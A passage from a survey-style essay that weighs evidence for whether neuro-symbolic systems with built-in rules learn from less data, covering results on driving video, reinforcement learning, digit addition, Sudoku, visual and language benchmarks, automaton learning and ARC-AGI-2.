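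The episode is also a reason for caution about the end-to-end baselines. If one change to the loss can raise a method from chance accuracy to the best result in the table, a GRU or Transformer tuned with similar care might also do considerably better. Until someone tries this, part of the rule's measured advantage may be due to extra engineering effort.

### Overtaking on real roads

Most of these tasks are synthetic, and Andreoni and colleagues say they know of no real-world temporal data with LTLf labels at the scale they needed. The closest to a field test is *Neuro-symbolic Complex Event Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, in which Boura and Katzouris applied NeSyA to ROAD, a set of videos filmed from a car in central Oxford. The task is to decide from a clip of six to ten frames whether one road user overtakes another and, if so, which one.

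The videos contain only 30 overtakes, which Boura and Katzouris cut into 92 clips. They added about 2,000 clips that start like an overtake but don't end in one, and kept this imbalance because it reflects real traffic. They split the data so that no video contributed clips to both the training and test sets. NeSyA recognised overtakes better than the purely neural baselines.

The rule for overtaking was imperfect, unlike the one for CAVIAR. No expert had defined an overtake, so Boura and Katzouris learned a four-state automaton from ROAD's annotations, which record each road user's actions and position in every frame. This automaton reaches an F1 score of about 0.87 when given the true annotations of the test clips, so some errors would remain even if the network read every frame correctly.

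NeSyA still did better with a roughly correct rule, which is encouraging because most developers will have a rule like that. The result is mixed evidence about saving data, however, because people had to annotate actions and positions frame by frame before anyone could learn the rule, and that work counts against the saving. The 92 positive clips also come from only 30 separate events, so a few unusual overtakes could change the scores.

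### Fewer trials in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement-learning studies, plots of reward against training show how many trials each agent needs to reach a given reward.

Umili and colleagues compared three agents on tasks in their Minecraft-style world, such as visiting several objects in a set order while avoiding others. A recurrent network learned only from the rewards. The DeepDFA agent, which they call a neural reward machine, also had the automaton for the task but had to learn what the objects look like. An ordinary reward machine had both the automaton and the correct symbols from the start, so it shows roughly what the DeepDFA agent could achieve with perfect grounding. Each agent trained ten times on each task, in one version of the world where it received its coordinates and in another where it received an image.

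The results depend on how often the agent receives an informative reward. With dense rewards, which rise as the automaton gets closer to its final state, the ordinary reward machine always reached the maximum of 100. The DeepDFA agent came close to that maximum, especially when it received coordinates as input, while the recurrent network settled early on a worse strategy. Here the rule clearly helps, and having to learn the symbols is only a small disadvantage.

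With sparse rewards, the agent receives a positive reward only for completing the task and a negative one for failing it irreversibly. On tasks without forbidden objects, the agent with the ordinary reward machine reached a reward of about 70 to 80 and then got worse, while the DeepDFA agent ended up only slightly above the recurrent network. On tasks with forbidden objects, both agents that used an automaton converged to a reward of 0. They had learned to avoid those objects but not to complete the task, so they earned no more than an agent that avoided every object would.

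These results are disappointing for data efficiency, although Umili and colleagues regard them as satisfying because the DeepDFA agent roughly matches the ordinary reward machine on the tasks with forbidden objects. Agents need the most trials when rewards are sparse, so saving data would help most there, but sparse rewards also give the agent too little information to learn the symbols. The dense rewards come from the automaton, so a developer needs some way to compute them in the environment. If that requires already knowing which object the agent has reached, the grounding problem is partly solved before training starts.

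*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) avoids the grounding problem by giving the agent the correct symbols. Its rules also suggest what to do next rather than define success, for example "pick up a key if it matches the door's colour and you are not carrying one". In Sutton's chess example, they would be advice on how to play.

The agent is a DQN, a standard network that estimates the value of each action, and the rules influence it in two ways. When it explores, it favours the actions the rules suggest. With four possible moves, one suggestion and a confidence setting of 0.8, it picks the suggested move with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 3 × 0.2), or 57%, instead of 25%. When it acts on what it has learned, it multiplies the estimated values by factors that are larger for suggested actions. Both influences weaken during training, so the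 agent can eventually choose other actions when the suggestions are bad.

Veronese and colleagues took rules that other researchers had learned on small, easy tasks and used them to advise an agent on harder ones. They compared this agent with a plain DQN and with a DQN that used a reward machine, running each five times. On an 8×8 grid with one key, the three did about equally well. With two or four keys, the advised agent's return was more than twice the plain DQN's. On a 16×16 grid, only the advised agent reached an acceptable return with one or two keys, and all three did badly with four. The advised agent also had the highest average return on two tasks in a simulated office. The reasoning added no more than about 5% to the running time.

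The advice therefore helped on tasks of medium difficulty, where undirected exploration rarely succeeds but a good hint is enough. The comparison leaves out the trials that other researchers used to learn the rules, although these took few resources because the maps were small. It may also favour the new agent somewhat, because Veronese and colleagues tuned the plain DQN on the easy tasks and kept its settings for the hard ones, but chose by experiment how quickly the advice should fade. On the 8×8 grid with four keys, other fade rates gave noticeably worse results.

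On the harder grids, even these plots give only a lower bound on the steps saved, because neither of the other agents caught up within the training limit, which was as high as 10 million steps. The bound is the number of steps the advised agent had left before that limit when it passed the other agents' final return.

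## What do results on images, video and language add?

Researchers have varied the size of the training set for adding handwritten digits, a simpler task than the temporal ones. Much of the early support for the claim of data efficiency came from this task, Sudoku, questions about pictures and small artificial languages. Most of the results below date from before 2025 and are now of historical interest, because networks without rules have since caught up on several of these tasks.

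### Adding handwritten digits

In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) used pairs of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each pair is labeled only with the sum of its digits, so images of a 3 and a 5 are labeled 8. DeepProbLog has addition defined in its program and trains a small network to recognize single digits. The comparison model, a plain convolutional network, takes both images at once and picks one of the 19 possible sums.

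*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), an extended version of the paper, compares the two models at three training-set sizes and adds a task with sums of two-digit numbers. The table gives the share of test sums each model got right.

| Task | Training examples | DeepProbLog | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |
| One-digit numbers | 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
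| One-digit numbers | 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| Two-digit numbers | 150 | 72.7% | 0.8% |
| Two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 87.2% | 1.3% |
| Two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 95.2% | 60.9% |

With one-digit numbers, DeepProbLog does almost as well on 3,000 examples as the plain network does on 30,000. If the network's accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of the data between the measured sizes, it needs about six times as many examples to match DeepProbLog's score at 300, and about eight times as many to match its score at 3,000. The score at 300 is uncertain because its standard deviation between runs is 25 points. With two-digit numbers, the plain network does worse on 15,000 examples than DeepProbLog does on 150, so it needs more than 100 times as many to match DeepProbLog.

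Very little of this has to do with vision. Two digits can be combined in 100 ways and four digits in 10,000, so 1,500 examples can cover at most 15% of the four-digit combinations. Most combinations in the test are therefore new to the plain network, while DeepProbLog only has to recognise ten digits. A digit reader trained on one-digit sums scored 93.4% on two-digit sums with no further training. DeepProbLog's program already contains the addition table and the meaning of tens and units, while the plain network has to learn both from the labels.

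The size of the saving also depends on which plain network is used for comparison. In the 2018 experiments, Manhaeve and colleagues also tested a plain network that applies the same layers to each image separately, so its only built-in knowledge is that both images show the same sort of thing. It learned faster than the first plain network and ended up more accurate, though still behind DeepProbLog. In the 2025 DeepLog experiments described earlier, a network without the rule nearly matched the system with it on one-digit sums, but not on longer ones.

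A known rule also helps when labels are wrong. With 60% of the training sums replaced by random numbers, the plain network's accuracy fell to 52.7%, while DeepProbLog still reached 92.9%. With 80% replaced, the plain network fell to 8.8%, while a version of DeepProbLog whose program allows for random labels reached 73.2% and estimated the share of bad labels at 80.3%. Random sums don't fit any consistent way of reading the digits, so they have less influence on a model that computes each sum from the digits it recognizes.

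### Twenty-five Sudoku boards against 216,000

Kong and colleagues claim a far larger data saving for Sudoku, in the comparison described earlier between NeurASP and a recurrent relational network. The original papers show that the figures of 25 and 216,000 are counts of different things, and that Kong and colleagues make mistakes in defending the comparison.

*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023; first version 2020) trains a network on pictures of whole Sudoku boards, with a label for each of the 81 cells. Twenty-five boards therefore supply 2,025 labelled cells. The digits come from a puzzle generator, so none are handwritten. The rules are used only after training, when a solver looks for the most probable reading of the board that satisfies them. The table gives the share of test boards that the system read without error.

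| Training boards | Network alone | Reading must contain no clashing digits | Puzzle must also have a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 49% | 71% |
| 17 | 31% | 62% | 80% |
| 19 | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| 21 | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| 23 | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 15 boards, the rules raise accuracy from 15% to 71%. The network alone reaches 72% with 19 boards, so the rules save about four boards. With 25 boards, the network reads everything correctly without help. The famous figure is the number of boards that a small network needs to learn to read generated digits, and it would be the same without the solver.

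(Kong and colleagues credit NeurASP only with grids that obey the rules, but Yang and colleagues found that it solved every test puzzle correctly.)

The relational network had a different task, because Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017), in *Recurrent Relational Networks*, gave it the digits as symbols. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but Kong and colleagues wrongly write that the network had to learn the visual representation as well. The figure of 216,000 covers all the training, validation and test puzzles. The training set had 180,000, which Palm and colleagues made from about 38,000 originals by filling in extra correct digits and swapping the names of the digits.

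Palm and colleagues built part of the puzzle's structure into the network by connecting each cell to the other cells in its row, column and box. The network passes messages along these connections for many rounds. The connections specify which cells constrain each other, but the network had to learn what the constraint is and how to search for a solution. It solved 96.6% of the hardest puzzles, which have only 17 digits filled in. When Palm and colleagues blanked out each cell's row and column number, it solved 96.7%, so the connections alone gave it the layout it needed.

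An ordinary Sudoku solver needs no training examples on that task because the digits are supplied as symbols, so the correct figure for the written rules is 0. The 25 boards are for a separate problem that the relational network was not given. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much a built-in rule helps a network learn.

It is also unclear whether the relational network "requires" 216,000 examples, since Palm and colleagues report only one training-set size. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024) lists an accuracy of 99.8% for the same type of network on easier puzzles, with 31 to 42 digits filled in. The network had apparently trained on only about 9,000 of these easier puzzles, since *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) gives the size of the whole dataset as 10,000. Its accuracy fell to 28.6% on puzzles with 17 to 34 digits filled in.

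Kong and colleagues cite this fall as proof that the network collapses even after 216,000 examples. But the network that collapsed seems to have trained only on the easier puzzles. The network trained on 180,000 examples saw puzzles with 17 to 34 digits filled in throughout its training, and it did well on them. The collapse is a real weakness, because a solver should work however many digits are filled in, but it doesn't show what the larger training set achieved.

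### Closer comparisons on Sudoku

The advantage of the rules shrinks when the systems being compared have more similar things to learn. *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which NeurASP used the rules only as a training signal, and the network had to learn to fill in the grid. The experiment used 70,000 boards, and the network solved 66.5% of the test puzzles. Even NeurASP, then, needs tens of thousands of boards when a network has to do the solving. The rules still reduced the labeling required, because nobody had to supply the solutions.

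Labels matter just as much for reading the digits. Seibt and colleagues' Sudoku task labels each completed grid of handwritten digits only as valid or invalid. The best system judged 89.7% of 4×4 grids correctly, but none did well on the full-size grids described earlier. NeurASP could learn from 25 boards because every cell had a label.

Other researchers asked networks to learn both the digits and the rules. The 98.3% mentioned earlier for SATNet on familiar puzzles was for digits supplied as symbols, and *SATNet* (2019) reports 63.2% for images. In *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023), a transformer that applies its layers repeatedly solved 93.5% of the image puzzles, against 64.8% for an improved SATNet. The transformer could learn without being given the Sudoku constraints, but adding them to its training let it learn from less data and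 converge faster.

Sudoku also shows how easily people can edit a written rule. Yang and colleagues added a line or two to the program, and the same digit reader could then be used for puzzles in which digits may not repeat on a diagonal or a knight's move apart. They had to retrain the reader on 70 boards for a variant with coloured cells.

Since 2025, networks without a solver have learned from far fewer puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau's small recursive network, described earlier, learned from 1,000 difficult puzzles from the Sudoku-Extreme set. In her tests of alternative designs, sending corrections back through only one step of the network cut accuracy from 87.4% to 56.5%, and using self-attention, the standard mechanism of a transformer, cut it to 74.7%. A researcher who had tried only one of these weaker versions would have credited the rules with a much larger benefit.

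General pretraining doesn't make up for an unsuitable model design. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,000 of these puzzles, solved none of 256 test puzzles, even with 32 attempts at each. Models trained the same way on grids with one or two blanks solved nearly all of their test puzzles, so the training itself worked.

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (November 2026) reports models that solve 100% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles in all three runs. The models learn an energy, a score that should be lowest for the correct grid, and the fastest training method took about 50 milliseconds to reach 99% on a development set. Kong and colleagues had said they would be refuted by a network that breaks the rules less than 1% of the time on puzzles unlike its training data, with no solver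 and no constraints built into its architecture. The perfect score doesn't meet that test, because the test puzzles are new but of a familiar kind, drawn from the same benchmark. It does undercut the broader impression that learned models always get some answers wrong.

Some recent figures deserve caution. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of Jolicoeur-Martineau's network on new puzzles declines late in training. Two other networks in the same comparison solved every training puzzle but stayed below 73% on new ones. In *Accelerating Training Speed of Tiny Recursive Models with Curriculum Guided Adaptive Recursion*, the training and test sets both consist of variants of the same 1,000 puzzles. If the split was random, the training set contains variants of almost every test puzzle, and a high score is weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles.

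### Questions about images and video

CLEVR is a set of computer-generated images of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many cubes stand behind the red ball. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which Mao and colleagues presented in 2018, became a standard example of data efficiency because it could learn to answer these questions from a tenth of the training data. It turns each question into a short program and runs the program on the objects in the image. It learns the visual meaning of words such as "red" and "cube" from the answers.

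Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* that the system uses a domain-specific programming language. That language has operations for picking out objects by colour or counting them, and the creators of CLEVR used very similar operations to generate its questions. The built-in knowledge therefore fits the test unusually well, much as the surveillance rule fitted the labels that Manginas and colleagues had produced with that rule.

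CLEVRER extends the idea to short videos of colliding objects. Its questions cover what happened, what caused it, what will happen next, and what would have happened if one object had been missing. The neural-symbolic system NS-DR led at first. It has separate parts for finding objects, predicting their motion and translating questions into programs. Its developers trained it with labelled objects and programs.

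Ding and colleagues then overtook it with an attention network that uses no programs. Their network splits each frame into object-like pieces without object labels, and it learns partly by filling in hidden pieces. This reversal was important because questions about causes and hypothetical events had seemed well suited to explicit reasoning. Splitting a scene into objects is still built-in structure, but it is much more general than a set of operations written for one family of questions.

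### New combinations of familiar words

Research on language has focused more on whether models can handle new combinations of familiar parts than on how many examples they need. SCAN is a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump left after walk twice" into a list of actions. In one version, the training data include "walk twice" and "run twice" but "jump" only on its own, and the model is tested on commands like "jump twice". In another, the training outputs have at most 22 actions and the test outputs have 24 to 48. A second benchmark, PCFG, runs similar tests with commands that edit strings of letters.

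Li and colleagues tested their Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine (NSR) on both. Unlike the temporal models, NSR is not given a finished rule. It turns the input into symbols, arranges them in a tree, and searches for a small program for each symbol, using general building blocks such as "add one", "if" and operations on lists. If the answer is wrong, it looks for a small change to the symbols, tree or programs that would correct it, and trains on the corrected version. From SCAN it learned, for example, that "twice" means joining a list to a copy of itself.

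| Model | SCAN, new uses of "jump" | SCAN, longer outputs | PCFG, new combinations | PCFG, longer commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 1.2% | 13.8% | 53% | 30% |
| Convolutional network | 69.2% | 0.0% | 56% | 31% |
| Transformer (best result listed) | 0.0% | 20.0% | 96% | 85% |
| Recurrent network that treats similar words alike | 99.1% | 15.9% | not tested | not tested |
| NeSS | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
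| NSR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The temporal experiments did not include a model that must learn the rule but can express it in a suitable form. NSR is such a model, and its perfect scores on SCAN and PCFG suggest that, on these tasks, a suitable form matters more than being given the exact rule. However, the examples in both datasets were generated from small functions that combine in a tree, so tree-structured programs are the ideal form for them.

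A neural-symbolic system can fail when its form doesn't suit the task. NeSS, an earlier system, has a stack machine, a simple device for storing and combining intermediate results, with operations suited to SCAN. Those operations can't represent PCFG commands that take two inputs, and its accuracy on PCFG was zero. Even on SCAN, its accuracy fell to about 20% in three runs out of five when Li and colleagues removed a component that sorts words into categories.

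Since all the models in such a comparison learn from the same data, the scores don't measure how many fewer examples one model needs than another. A small translation experiment suggests that the networks lacked varied examples, and that more of the same kind might not have helped. Its 10,000 English–French training pairs include 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", where "daxy" is an invented adjective, and the test puts "daxy" into eight new phrases such as "you are not daxy". A Transformer got 14.4% right, while NeSS and NSR got everything right.

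HINT, a set of handwritten arithmetic expressions with only the result as a label, separates familiar from unfamiliar problems more finely.

| Test expressions | Transformer | NSR |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training, new handwriting | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| New, but of familiar length and value | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| Longer | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| Larger values | 10.9% | 83.2% |
| Longer and with larger values | 19.0% | 58.2% |

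NSR's programs bring no advantage on expressions like those in the training set, where the Transformer, trained on the same examples, did equally well. NSR does better only on longer expressions and larger values, especially larger values. It is also far from perfect on images, averaging 76.0% over the five tests when given handwritten expressions, compared with 90.1% when given the expressions as symbols.

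Li and colleagues expect NSR to have difficulty outside such benchmarks. Real language has many noisy concepts, which would slow the search for programs. NSR's programs also always return a single answer, even when a sentence may have several good translations.

Their comparison also leaves out a competing method from the previous year. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small tasks, each with its own meanings for the words. The network learned to infer the meaning of a new word from a few examples and use the word in new combinations, with no grammar or program inside it. Lake and Baroni also tested the method on SCAN and on COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas.

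This is strong evidence that a network can acquire the skill without built-in rules, but someone still has to design the training tasks. Li and colleagues point out that Lake's earlier 2019 system trained on samples from a grammar resembling SCAN's. When people design the data this way, they supply part of the structure through it, as with the rearranged Sudoku puzzles.

### How networks without rules caught up

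More data explains little of how neural networks caught up with neural-symbolic systems. It plausibly explains the result on one-digit addition, where a large training set contains each of the 100 pairs of digits hundreds of times, so a network can learn the addition table. On Sudoku, later networks used fewer original puzzles than earlier ones, about 38,000 in 2017 and 1,000 in 2025. Ding and colleagues did not use the program labels that NS-DR had needed, and Lake and Baroni changed what the network was trained on.

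The early gaps therefore reflected the weaknesses of the networks of the time as well as the value of the rules. Ten times as much data might not have helped those networks much. In the *SATNet* experiments, a conventional network learned its training puzzles but solved at most 0.04% of new ones.

Catching up has been hardest where the test includes cases the training data can't cover, such as the longer sums in the DeepLog experiments. A developer can often tell in advance whether an application will face such cases. Inspecting the same short sequence of steps in a factory every day is similar to the tests in the first two rows of the HINT table, where the two approaches tied. The last row is closer to the task of a system that must handle sequences ten times longer than any in its records.

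## What happens when the rules are missing or wrong?

Most of the models in the experiments so far started with a correct rule, and in many tasks the researchers used that same rule to produce the labels. In practice, nobody may know the rule, or the person who writes it down may get it wrong. A model can then learn the rule from data, but that takes extra examples.

### Learning an automaton by gradient descent

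Umili and colleagues introduced DeepDFA in 2024 as a method for learning automata, although their later work on images assumes the rule is known. The 2024 system receives sequences of symbols, each labelled "accept" or "reject", and searches for an automaton that explains the labels. It has no perception problem to solve because its input contains no images.

Gradient descent makes small changes, which an automaton doesn't allow because it either moves to a state or doesn't. DeepDFA therefore replaces each definite move with probabilities. Every possible move has a trainable score, and the probability of moving to a state is proportional to exp(score/*τ*), where *τ* is called the temperature. Each state also has a score that sets its probability of accepting. The temperature starts at 1 and falls by 0.1% after each pass through the data, which moves the probabilities toward 0 and 1.

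Take a machine that should accept a series if it contains an even number of faults. It needs two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". Suppose that partway through training the right move always has a score of 2 and the wrong one a score of 0. Each right move then has a probability of 0.88. Suppose also that "even" accepts with probability 0.88 and "odd" with probability 0.12. For a series of two faults, the calculation goes as follows:

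- After the first fault, the machine is in "odd" with probability 0.88 and in "even" with probability 0.12.
- After the second, it is in "even" with probability 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79, and in "odd" with probability 0.21.
- It accepts with probability 0.79 × 0.88 + 0.21 × 0.12 = 0.72.

The correct label is "accept", so the loss is −ln 0.72, or 0.33, and training raises the scores of both right moves. It also slightly raises the chance that "odd" accepts, a mistake that training on series with a single fault has to correct. If the temperature were halved and the scores stayed the same, each right move would have a probability of 0.98 and the machine would accept with probability 0.95. Near zero temperature, every probability is almost exactly 0 or 1 and the network behaves as an ordinary automaton.

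Long series probably cause much of this hardening by themselves. If each move is right with a probability of 0.88, the machine is in the correct state only 50.01% of the time after 30 symbols, which is no better than guessing. It needs a probability above 0.998 to be in the correct state 95% of the time. This may be why Umili and colleagues found that the soft and hard versions had the same accuracy from a temperature of about 0.8. The temperature reaches roughly that level after 200 passes, the most they allowed.

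The developer has to choose a maximum number of states and should set it generously. For a 20-state automaton, the best results came with a maximum of 70 or more. After training, a standard algorithm merges states that give the same results for every possible sequence of later symbols.

### How many sequences a missing rule costs

Umili and colleagues first tested DeepDFA on the Tomita languages, a standard set of seven small automata with two to five states and two symbols. The training sets had between 315 and 3,423 series of up to 30 symbols, and the test series were 90 symbols long. DeepDFA scored 100% on all seven and recovered the right number of states every time.

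The table shows Umili and colleagues' results on larger, randomly generated automata. Some of these have redundant states, so the smallest correct automaton can have fewer states than the one that generated the labels.

| States generated | Symbols | Training series | Correct labels: accuracy, states found | 1% wrong labels: accuracy, states found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3,341 | 100%, 8.0 | 93.6%, 11.5 |
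| 10 | 3 | 4,197 | 100%, 10.6 | 95.1%, 37.2 |
| 20 | 2 | 3,435 | 100%, 14.0 | 99.6%, 14.7 |
| 20 | 3 | 4,213 | 99.9%, 18.7 | 96.0%, 34.9 |
| 30 | 2 | 12,805 | 100%, 22.6 | 99.6%, 22.6 |
| 30 | 3 | 13,557 | 100%, 28.0 | 98.7%, 55.1 |

Each automaton had only one size of training set, so these figures don't show the smallest number of series needed. The counting bound from the learning-theory calculation gives a rough idea. There are at most *n*^(*kn*) · 2^*n* automata with *n* states and *k* symbols. For the same 5% error and 5% risk of failure, about 450 series are sufficient for five states and two symbols, and about 3,900 for 20 states and three symbols. By this estimate, learning a missing rule takes between a few hundred and a few thousand labelled series even when the symbols are perfectly known, while a developer who also has the rule needs none.

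Unlike the temporal experiments on images, the Tomita experiments also compare an ordinary recurrent network with a model that has the form of an automaton but must learn the rule. Both learned from the same series. On six of the seven languages, the best recurrent network was perfect or almost perfect on series of 60 symbols. On the sixth language, which accepts a series if the counts of its two symbols differ by a multiple of three, the best recurrent network averaged 92.6%. For small rules, then, the automaton's form improved accuracy mainly where the model had to keep an exact count.

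### Wrong labels

The errors in the table come from flipping 1% of the training labels. DeepDFA loses at most about six points of accuracy, partly because Umili and colleagues averaged only the best five of ten runs with correct labels but all ten with wrong labels. The wrong labels harm the learned automata more than the accuracy. In two of the three cases with three symbols, the automaton nearly doubled in size, and in the other it more than tripled, so a person would have much more to read.

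Noise harms exact methods far more. DFA-inductor uses a logic solver to find the smallest automaton that agrees with every label. With correct labels, it matched DeepDFA on automata of up to 20 states but ran out of memory at 30. With 1% of the labels wrong, it ran out of memory on five of the seven Tomita languages. On the other two, it returned automata with 12 and 10 states instead of the correct two and three, and its accuracy fell to about 95%. The solver has to add states to account for each wrong label, whereas gradient descent can leave a few labels unexplained.

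On the fifth Tomita language, DeepDFA still reached 100% with up to 15% of the labels wrong, or about 300 of 1,991 series. DeepProbLog, which had the rule of addition built in, tolerated an even larger share of random labels in the digit experiments described earlier. Systematic errors would be more dangerous than random ones. If every annotator mislabels the same kind of series in the same way, a model that learns rules will learn that mistake as a rule.

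### Learning the rule and the symbols together

When the inputs are images, a model that lacks the rule has to learn both the rule and how to read the images from the same label. Suppose pictures of a 2, a 3 and a 4 carry the label 9. "Add the digits" fits the label if the network reads 2, 3, 4, but "take the largest" fits if it reads any of the pictures as a 9, and "multiply" fits if it reads 1, 3, 3. The model can only choose between these explanations by finding a rule and a way of reading that work for many series at once.

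Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, describe several systems that learn the rules from data. MetaAbd, by Dai and Muggleton, searches for a logic program while it trains the perception network, using the expectation-maximization method described earlier. According to Thoma and colleagues, it beat end-to-end networks on accuracy and data efficiency. NSIL, by Cunnington and colleagues, alternates between training the network on its current guess at the concepts and searching for logical rules that fit those concepts. *Deep Symbolic Learning* (2022) trains the perception and rule-learning parts as one network, and learns to add handwritten digits without being given the rule of addition.

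Thoma and colleagues use evolution instead. Their input is a series of eight handwritten digits, in which a 1 means "true" and a 2 means "false". A hidden list of rules determines whether the answer is yes or no, and later rules override earlier ones. In one example, the answer is yes if the first three statements are false, but no if the fourth is also true. The answer is no if the fifth and sixth are false, but yes if the seventh is also true, unless the eighth is true as well.

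The system starts with no rules and an untrained network. In each generation, it produces variants that keep the parent's rules, add a random rule, or shorten the newest rule. Each variant comes in two versions, one with the parent's network weights and one with fresh random weights. All of them train for five passes through 20,000 labelled series, and the system then selects one of the most improved as the next parent. A run ends when the selected variant gets 99% of a separate validation set right, or after 500 generations.

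The median accuracy approached 99% across 150 runs with 30 hidden rule lists. Thoma and colleagues also trained an end-to-end network on the same data, with the same type of image reader. Its median passed 98%, but its results varied widely because some networks failed to converge. The one-point gap between the medians means little, since the evolutionary runs stop at 99% by design.

The neural-symbolic system showed no gain in data efficiency here, but the experiment was unlikely to reveal one. Eight true-or-false statements have 256 combinations, and Thoma and colleagues use only the 88 for which the example list gives an answer. The 20,000 training series therefore repeat each combination more than 200 times on average, in different handwriting, which is enough for a network to memorize the 88 answers. Testing it on combinations that never appeared in training, or cutting the training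 set to a few hundred series, would have been more informative.

Evolving the rules also took much more computation than training the end-to-end network, which took 100 passes in total. A single generation trains about 20 networks or more for five passes each, and one run needed 74 generations. Thoma and colleagues describe the extra computation as a trade-off for interpretability and consider it worthwhile where people must be able to inspect a decision.

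That run also spent generations 3 to 21 stuck on a poor solution, a danger specific to learning both parts together. Suppose evolution adds the rule "if the first two statements are true, answer yes". The network can then learn to read every image as true, and the model answers yes to everything. If 60% of the labels are yes, it scores 60%, which beats a correct but incomplete set of rules that often gives no answer. Most runs eventually moved on to better solutions. Thoma and colleagues had hoped that also training the network to reconstruct the images would help, but it made no measurable difference.

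### Inferring a program from a few examples

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can write the rules in advance, and two to six pairs are too few to train an ordinary network from scratch.

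*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, which attempts these puzzles without a neural network. It runs an evolutionary search for the program that best compresses the examples, meaning a short program that leaves few errors. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on concepts that nearly all people share, guide the search. AlexNot solves 13.33% of the public evaluation set. Each puzzle takes about 30 seconds of processor time and costs $0.000035.

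That is close to the third-best contest score of 2025, which ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, lists as 12.6% at $0.20 per puzzle. But scores rose sharply in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one strong entry that also looks for programs, but its programs come from a pretrained language model.

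| System | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | public evaluation set |
| NVARC, the 2025 winner | 24.0% | private set |
| AlexNot combined with NVARC | 31.53% | contest leaderboard |
| A 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch | 35.69% | public leaderboard |
| Frieder's program-writing agents | 87.22% | public leaderboard |
| Fields Model, the 2026 winner | 91.25% | private set |

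The puzzle sets differ, so small gaps in the table aren't meaningful. AlexNot's developers could also look at the public puzzles while they built it, which contestants can't do with the private set. AlexNot is far behind the current leaders but uses very little computing power. Frieder's agents had four graphics processors for twelve hours, or about 12 minutes of processor time per puzzle if they had 240 puzzles.

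AlexNot shows that a system can sometimes infer a rule from fewer than ten examples, compared with the thousands of series in the automaton experiments. It can do so because its developers had already supplied concepts that suit the puzzles, and a short program built from those concepts leaves few alternatives. A language model brings a much larger stock of concepts from its pretraining. In both cases, the knowledge that makes a few examples sufficient has come from people, either directly or through their writing. (Case and Danger also applied a version of AlexNot to sequences, and it rediscovered known differential equations from small, noisy sets of measurements over time.)

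### When the given rule is wrong

Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can make a model worse, but they report no experiment that tests this. In the experiments described earlier, Boura and Katzouris's imperfect rule for overtaking still helped, and using only half of the rules helped on some of Lorello and colleagues' tasks but not on others.

The driver rule shows why errors in a rule can have different effects. Suppose the developer forgets about tiredness and writes a rule that forbids going fast only after a blocked road. If every image were read correctly, and each symbol were true half the time independently of the others, this rule would misjudge one in eight sequences of two images. The developer would see 87.5% accuracy and start looking for the mistake.

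But if the network learns its symbols through the faulty rule, sequence accuracy may not reveal the mistake. The network can fit every label by outputting "blocked" whenever the driver is tired or the road is blocked. Sequence accuracy then rises to 100%, even though the rule is still wrong and the symbol is now wrong too.

Training can't mask an error about timing in this way. Suppose the developer writes that the car must not be going fast at either of the two steps after a blocked road. The network reads one image at a time, so it can't distinguish a fast car one step after a blocked road from a fast car two steps after. No reading of the images therefore fits all the labels. Even if the network read every image correctly, the model would misjudge about 5% of three-image series under the same assumptions, and this error would remain visible however long it trained.

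A developer should therefore not take high sequence accuracy as evidence that a rule is right. A few images with labels for each symbol would expose the false "blocked" and would take little work compared with labelling every image.

The effect of a wrong rule also depends on how the rule enters the model. A fixed rule layer applies it to every input. With a training penalty, the network can go against the rule where the labels contradict it, which helps when the rule is wrong but hurts when it is correct. With DeepDFA, a developer could set the initial matrices from the written rule and let training adjust them, but the adjusted rule would need checking again.

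### Should the work of writing rules count as data?

Researchers usually count the training series but not the work of obtaining the rule. That is fair if the rule already exists, as with a safety regulation or a factory manual, but less fair if an expert has to work it out or if researchers have to learn it from detailed annotations, as with overtaking.

The effort of writing a rule and the labeling it saves are easier to compare in hours of work than in examples. In the earlier calculation for series of three digits, knowing the exact rule instead of just its size reduced the number of examples that was enough from 760 to 360 for a three-state automaton, and from 5,500 to 360 for an eleven-state one. If a person needs half a minute to label a series, the first reduction saves a little over three hours and the second about 43. An expert who can write and check a three-state rule in ten minutes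 therefore saves work, but a week of meetings to agree on one would take longer than the labeling it replaces, at least for a single model.

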